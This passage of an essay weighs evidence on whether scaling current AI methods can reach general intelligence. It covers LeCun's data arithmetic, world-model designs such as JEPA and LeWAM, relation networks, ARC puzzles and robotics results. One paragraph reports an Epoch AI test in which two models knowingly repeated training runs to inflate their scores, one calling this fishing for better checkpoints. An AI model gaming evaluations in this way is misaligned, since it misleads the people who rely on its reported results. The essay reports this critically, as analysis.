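The multiplication is right in both versions. LeCun's 2024 claim that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through the text is also right, assuming 250 words a minute and three words for every four tokens. In 2024 he calculated that the child had taken in about fifty times as much data as the text contained, and he took this as proof that text is "really not that much data". Now he says that the two amounts are about equal. Most of the change comes from a tenfold cut in his figure for the optic nerve, and the rest comes from larger training sets and more bytes per token.

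If the amounts of video and text are equal, the argument has to rest on what the bytes contain. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun accepts that video is redundant but says it is dense with information about how the world works. Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed. The sentence "unsupported objects fall", for example, takes 24 bytes, about as much as a child's optic nerve carries in 12 millionths of a second. Counting bytes therefore can't settle whether more can be learned from video or from text.

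Children blind from birth also pose a problem for the calculation, because they receive none of this visual data yet learn to reason about objects, places and causes. They touch, hear and move things, so their case supports LeCun's view that intelligence needs contact with some kind of world, but not his emphasis on the amount of data.

His argument would be stronger if he compared how many words children and models need to learn language. A four-year-old has heard perhaps a few tens of millions of words, and a language model is trained on something like a million times as many to reach its current fluency. This is strong evidence that children learn language far more efficiently. But slow learning puts a ceiling on a model only if the examples run out first. The calculation also applies only to training on text alone, and the leading models now learn from pictures as well.

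### Problems on paper and in the kitchen

LeCun also replies by pointing to what machines still cannot do. In Paris in July 2026, he added household robots to his usual example of driving and said that no machine can do what a house cat does. In an exchange that month, Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, said that models already surpass most people on most problems that can be solved on paper. LeCun again answered with robots and driving.

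Wilson and LeCun can both be right, since Wilson's claim fits the results on mathematics, programming and easy visual questions, and LeCun's fits the robot tests. They disagree about which of these results matter for general intelligence, and that depends partly on whether general intelligence is defined to include motor skill.

Wilson's qualification is also more important than it sounds, because whoever writes a problem down has already decided which facts matter, what the options are and what would count as an answer. A doctor reading a written case, for example, doesn't have to notice that the patient limps. Anyone testing whether models have the common sense that Marcus and Davis described would want to test that earlier stage too. One objection to LeCun is that a robot may fail because of its hands or its slow reactions. The washing-machine test, which needed almost no planning, suggests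 that this is often the reason.

### Inventing a training method

If current methods do have a ceiling, AI systems might still get past it by inventing better ones. In October 2026, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They examined whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it. Each had to devise a new technique that beat a strong existing one, with no internet access and 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for training.

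GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed down training, and seems to have reused known ideas. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Newer models that already knew of the human technique did better but still could not match it, so the difficulty lay in making the idea work as well as in having it.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score. The records of their reasoning show that both knew the repeats would falsely inflate their results. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models had correctly worked out what caused the higher scores, so this is a problem of honesty rather than of causal understanding, and possibly a result of training that rewards scores.

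The test covers one technique, chosen because it had worked, and no human team attempted the same task within the same budget. Most researchers would probably also fail if asked to invent a notable technique. The companies report better results on more routine work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental research between major changes of approach. Still, the contrast with the Riemann hypothesis supports Marcus's expectation that models do best where a computer can check the answer, because experiments in machine learning are slow, expensive and noisy, unlike proof checking.

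### What counts as the same method?

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. About three-quarters thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Todd's review shows that AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics were inaccurate. Nobody can score this forecast in the same way, because it is unclear what "current approaches" included. By the time of the survey, OpenAI had released models trained by trial and error to reason at length. Some respondents may have been thinking of those models, and others of a larger version of GPT-4.

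LeCun's wording has the same problem. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that we will not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). If a system reaches it after training on text, pictures, code and trial and error, and also keeps notes and runs programs, LeCun could say that its developers did much more than scale up a language model. If no system reaches it, he is also right. A claim about "scaling alone" becomes unfalsifiable when its defenders decide only afterwards what counts as more than scaling.

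Defenders of scaling can do the same thing in reverse. Todd names four drivers of progress: training on text, trial and error, more computation per answer, and the software that turns a model into an agent. He has called agents "the next stage of scaling". But building better software around a model is ordinary engineering, and if it counts as scaling, it is hard to think of an improvement that would not. Defenders can then explain any failure by saying that developers have not scaled enough yet. Sutton's "search and learning" is nearly as broad as this use of "scaling".

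GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed the harness to preserve the model's memory. The network was no larger, had no more training and generated less text, so the gain did not come from scaling as defined at the start of this section.

Since 2019 developers have given language models new kinds of data, rewards for success, room to write out intermediate steps, memory, and access to programs. Nobody is known to have given the leading models a built-in concept of an object or a cause. The models' progress therefore counts against Marcus's claim that machines need such concepts from the start, whether or not that progress is called scaling. It counts much less against LeCun's claim about text, because developers did go beyond text. The Riemann proof depended on a proof checker that people had built and on a mathematician's guidance, but neither contains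 a theory of the physical world.

It also matters whether an addition remains necessary. Alexander reports that the best AI forecasters are usually specialised systems with their own harnesses, but that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. If general models can soon get the same result without an addition, then it made the result possible earlier but didn't supply something that scaling could not. An addition that they still need after several generations is more likely to be something that scaling cannot supply.

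Both sides could make their claims testable by naming the ingredients, the task and a date in advance. A critic might predict that no system trained only on text and images, however large it is and however much trial and error it does on a computer, will be able to use a robot to run an unfamiliar kitchen by 2030. Testing premise 3 directly would require training several large models that differ in only one ingredient. Only a few companies can afford to do this, and they publish little about what goes into their models.

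## Do systems designed around causes and objects do better?

Researchers have built systems around several of the abilities that critics say general-purpose models lack, which allows an indirect test of premise 3. If weak causal and relational reasoning holds general-purpose models back, systems designed for such reasoning should perform better, or at least match them with less data.

### Comparing every pair of objects

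Nobody can tell whether any rubber object in a picture is the same size as the yellow cylinder by looking at one object at a time. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, designed the relation network for questions of this kind. It computes

answer = f(Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q)),

where q is the question and the sum runs over every pair of objects oᵢ and oⱼ. The small network g examines one pair, and f turns the total into an answer. The designers build in the habit of comparing pairs, and training determines what the comparisons are. Ten objects make 100 ordered pairs, counting each object with itself, so an ordinary network would have to learn the same comparison 100 times over. A relation network learns it once. Nor does anyone tell it what an object is. It treats each cell of a coarse grid laid over the picture as one, even if the cell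 shows only background.

The relation network scored 95.5% on CLEVR, a benchmark of questions about computer-generated blocks, balls and cylinders. People scored 92.6%, and the best earlier system scored 68.5%. When Santoro and colleagues tuned the earlier design, it reached 76.6%, so about 19 of the 27 points of improvement are due to the new design. In another experiment, the network inferred which of ten moving coloured balls were joined by invisible springs or rods, and it got every connection right in 93% of scenes.

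The contrast was clearest on a simpler set of pictures, each with six flat shapes. An image network with the new module got more than 94% of the relational questions right, while one without it levelled off at 63%. Santoro and colleagues concluded that networks without a dedicated relational part might be "completely incapable" of some very simple relational tasks, but the ceiling they predicted did not last.

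Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, made the general case for such designs. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer one explanation over another that fits the data equally well. For example, image networks of the time assumed that nearby parts of a picture are most relevant to each other, which helps in finding edges but not in finding the shape furthest from the grey one. Battaglia and colleagues proposed graph networks, in which the designer can specify which things interact and the network learns how they do. They acknowledged that a strong assumption reduces the data needed when it is right but does harm when it is wrong, and called it "a rational choice" to use somewhat more data in exchange for flexibility when data and computing power are cheap.

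Both became much cheaper, and most researchers chose flexibility. The transformer, which appeared in the same month as the relation network, also compares pairs. It calculates how much information each position should take from every other. Ashish Vaswani, the first author of the transformer paper, is also one of Battaglia's co-authors. The relation network has largely disappeared as a separate module, but nearly every language model uses a looser version of its central idea.

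Marcus could fairly count this as some evidence that built-in structure matters, but comparing pairs is a very weak assumption. It applies equally to words, pixels and musical notes, and includes nothing about solid objects, places or causes. Graph networks remain useful where people know the graph in advance, as with the atoms and bonds of a molecule.

### Predicting a summary of the next state

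LeCun's proposal changes what the network has to predict, but it doesn't build in objects or causes either. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns camera images into lists of numbers that summarize them. A second network, the predictor, predicts the summary of a part it has not received, such as the next frame. The summary can keep the path of a ball and leave out the position of every blade of grass, which a network that predicts pixels would have to guess.

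This creates a problem, because the encoder can make its summaries perfectly predictable by giving every frame the same numbers. The predictions are then useless. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA has gone into preventing it.

The most thorough robot test is in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which came from Meta while LeCun worked there. The researchers first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict summaries of the hidden parts. They note that these predictions don't account for the effects of an agent's actions. So they trained a new predictor on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, this time including data on the arm's movements. Pearl's hierarchy would predict the need for this step.

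The researchers give the model a picture of the goal. The model predicts a summary of the result of each of hundreds of possible movements, selects the movements whose summaries are closest to that of the goal, and refines them over ten rounds. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and replans.

They tested it on arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. The table compares it with Octo, a system that learns to imitate recorded robot movements without predicting their results.

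| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Octo had first learned from over a million robot recordings, so V-JEPA 2 did better with far less robot data. But the set-up of each task must have mattered a good deal, because the robot placed boxes much more often than it succeeded at grasping alone, even though placing a box requires grasping it. For the placing tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

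A second comparison is between a model that predicts pixels and one that predicts summaries. Cosmos, which generates video, took four minutes to choose each movement and never placed an object. V-JEPA 2, which predicts summaries, took 16 seconds and placed the cup in 80% of trials in the same laboratory. Because it was faster, V-JEPA 2 could also consider ten times as many candidate movements per round, so the test doesn't show whether it did better because of its predictions or its wider search. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, cites another study, which found that video models' internal states are useful for choosing actions because the models are trained to predict, not to reconstruct the picture.

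V-JEPA 2's efficiency does not extend to video. It trained on a million hours, more than 60 times the 16,000 hours that LeCun calculates a four-year-old has been awake. It also improved with scale. A larger network, more videos, longer training and higher resolution together raised its average score on six recognition tests from 84.2% to 88.2%. If JEPA is the right design, it may still need scaling.

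### Smaller models and a large company

Later versions are much smaller. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 15 million parameters that trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. One added penalty prevents collapse by pushing the model's summaries to spread out in a bell curve in every direction. The model learns from recordings without rewards and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks.

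LeWorldModel had trouble with tasks that involve a lot of contact between objects. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar network to propose actions as well as predict their results. Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. On a task called Transport, it succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 2.8%. LeWorldModel starts its search from random movements, while LeWAM starts from movements it has learned are sensible and then improves them using its predictions. Doing well on these tasks therefore took something like habit as well as a good world model.

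Distant goals remain a problem. On four of the tasks, LeWAM reached goals 100 steps away 46.2% of the time, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel. When Fu and colleagues trained LeWAM to imitate whole tasks without a picture of the goal, it was only competitive with established methods, both in simulation and on physical robots.

LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, has shown less so far. It launched in January 2026, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* reports that the company plans to publish its research. But V-JEPA 2 is Meta's work, LeWorldModel lists LeCun under New York University, and LeWAM has other authors. In September, Begeek's *World models* (2026) described the whole sector, including AMI Labs, as silent about its products, and suggested that the companies do not want to tip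 off competitors. The case for JEPA therefore rests mainly on published experiments by universities and Meta.

*From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that LeCun's design does not differ in kind from a language model, and that he confuses a language model's output with what it represents. The model outputs words, but its internal activity can encode the state of a world, as Othello-GPT's does. Zhu adds that text prediction can train several skills at once. Completing "she dropped the glass and it" means predicting the result of an action, and completing "the glass broke because she" means inferring the action from its result. This is a fair answer to the claim that language models cannot have world models, but it does not address the more practical claim that summaries learned from video are a more efficient way to control a robot.

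### Pictures, states and actions

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, uses "world model" more broadly. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), which she wrote with her team there, classifies the systems by their output.

| Type | Output | Test of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Pictures | It looks right |
| Simulator | The state of the world, such as shapes, positions and forces | Geometry and physics hold up when a person or program uses them |
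| Planner | Actions | The agent reaches its goal |

A renderer can produce a flawless flight over a city whose buildings fall apart when someone tries to drive between them. V-JEPA 2 with its robot predictor is a planner. Li thinks simulators matter most, because architects can use them to measure things and robots can train in them. She expects, though it hasn't been shown yet, that the same knowledge will eventually support rendering, planning and simulation, so that a model able to draw a cup from any angle could also work out what happens when someone pushes it.

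World Labs' newest model is mainly a renderer with some features of a simulator. *Atlas* (2026), published on 1 September, introduces the model, a transformer trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. Its designers built in some information about space. Each picture enters the model with a position in three dimensions, and users specify exact camera positions for the output. Given one photograph of a garden, Atlas draws the view from the air and invents the surroundings. Adding a second photograph determines how the cottage next door looks, and a third does the same for the main house.

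World Labs reports that Atlas beats models made only for 3D reconstruction and keeps improving with more training computation. These are the company's claims about its own product. If they are right, they don't fully support either camp, because a general design overtook specialised ones, as Sutton would predict, but did so with a spatial framework that people built into it. They also don't show that Atlas can reason about causes, since a model can draw the far side of a house correctly without being able to predict what would happen if someone removed a wall.

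### Programs without a network

AlexNot, the program without a neural network, is the purest test of built-in knowledge. Case and Danger gave it pattern-matchers for the kind of basic ideas that ARC puzzles rely on, such as movement, counting and sameness. For each puzzle, it evolves a population of short programs and keeps those that describe the examples most compactly. For instance, a program that moves each shape down until it hits something is shorter than one that reproduces the examples by listing every coloured cell, and it is more likely to work on the next grid.

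It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using only 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this with the top three entries in the 2025 contest, which scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. Those entries were tested on a private set of puzzles, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the difference in cost is too large for that to matter.

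When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the neural system that won in 2025, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, more than either system alone, so the two must solve partly different puzzles. Case and Danger take this as support for mixing the approaches, and say they do not want a return to purely symbolic AI.

Another kind of hybrid has done far better. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on the 2025 contest, describes the year's main theme as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises its program for a single puzzle. The company Poetiq applied the idea to GPT-5.2 without retraining it. Its software has the model write code for each puzzle, run it, check the result and fix the errors (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*). A general-purpose model therefore writes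 the symbols and basic concepts that people supply in AlexNot. GPT-6 Astra's score of 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 is far higher than AlexNot's, but AlexNot costs far less to run than any other system.

### Specialists and generalists

Language models now lead Playground's index of robot-control systems, even though robotics is where designs based on the physical world should have the clearest advantage. In June 2026 Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug, and said that the geometry, motion and contact involved are much more complex than predicting the next word (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026).

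The best factory figure comes from a system made for robots. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a self-reported proof of concept, with known parts in a known place. It is subject to Li's warning in June that almost all robot demonstrations use narrow sets of objects and short tasks in constrained settings, and that none had been validated at the complexity or duration of real use. The earlier Gemini Robotics models were also adapted from Google's general-purpose Gemini, so this family's success is poor evidence that robots need a different foundation.

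| Design | Breadth | Data efficiency | Against general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation network | Pictures, short texts and moving balls, with separate training for each | Better than older networks in principle, but CLEVR took 700,000 training questions | Transformers absorbed the idea |
| V-JEPA 2 | Recognising actions in video; a few robot skills | Very good for robot data, poor for video | No direct robot comparison |
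| LeWAM | Ten simulated tasks and some physical ones | Good, with a network of 17 million parameters | No direct comparison |
| Atlas | Many kinds of 3D scene | Unclear | The company compares it with specialised models |
| AlexNot | Grid puzzles and simple scientific equations | Excellent, because people supply the basic concepts | Far behind |

None of these systems is known to have beaten general-purpose models outside the domain it was designed for. It has been more common for language models to move into specialized areas such as robot control and grid puzzles. So far, designing for objects or causes has made systems more efficient within a domain, and sometimes faster, but not more general.

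Critics can reply that the comparison has been very unequal. LeWAM has about a ten-thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3 had in 2020, and nobody has spent as much on a JEPA as on a leading language model. This is a good reason not to dismiss these designs, but it also means nobody has tested whether they would go further with equal resources.

If a system designed around causes and objects won at the tasks it was built for, that would show little, because specialised programs have beaten general ones at chess for decades. Stronger evidence would come from a model trained on video that, with no special preparation, found hidden faults in ACED-Repair's simulated systems better than GPT-6 Astra does. That would suggest that learning how objects behave helps a system investigate causes in other areas too, which is what the critics mean when they call such reasoning basic to intelligence.

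Even then, researchers would need to know how the two kinds of model improve with size. Suppose they trained both on the same data at five different sizes. If the video model reached every score with a tenth of the computation but the language model also kept improving, the video model would be more efficient, but the language model would show no sign of a ceiling. If the language model levelled off while the video model kept improving, critics would have the direct evidence for premise 3 that they have lacked since 2019.
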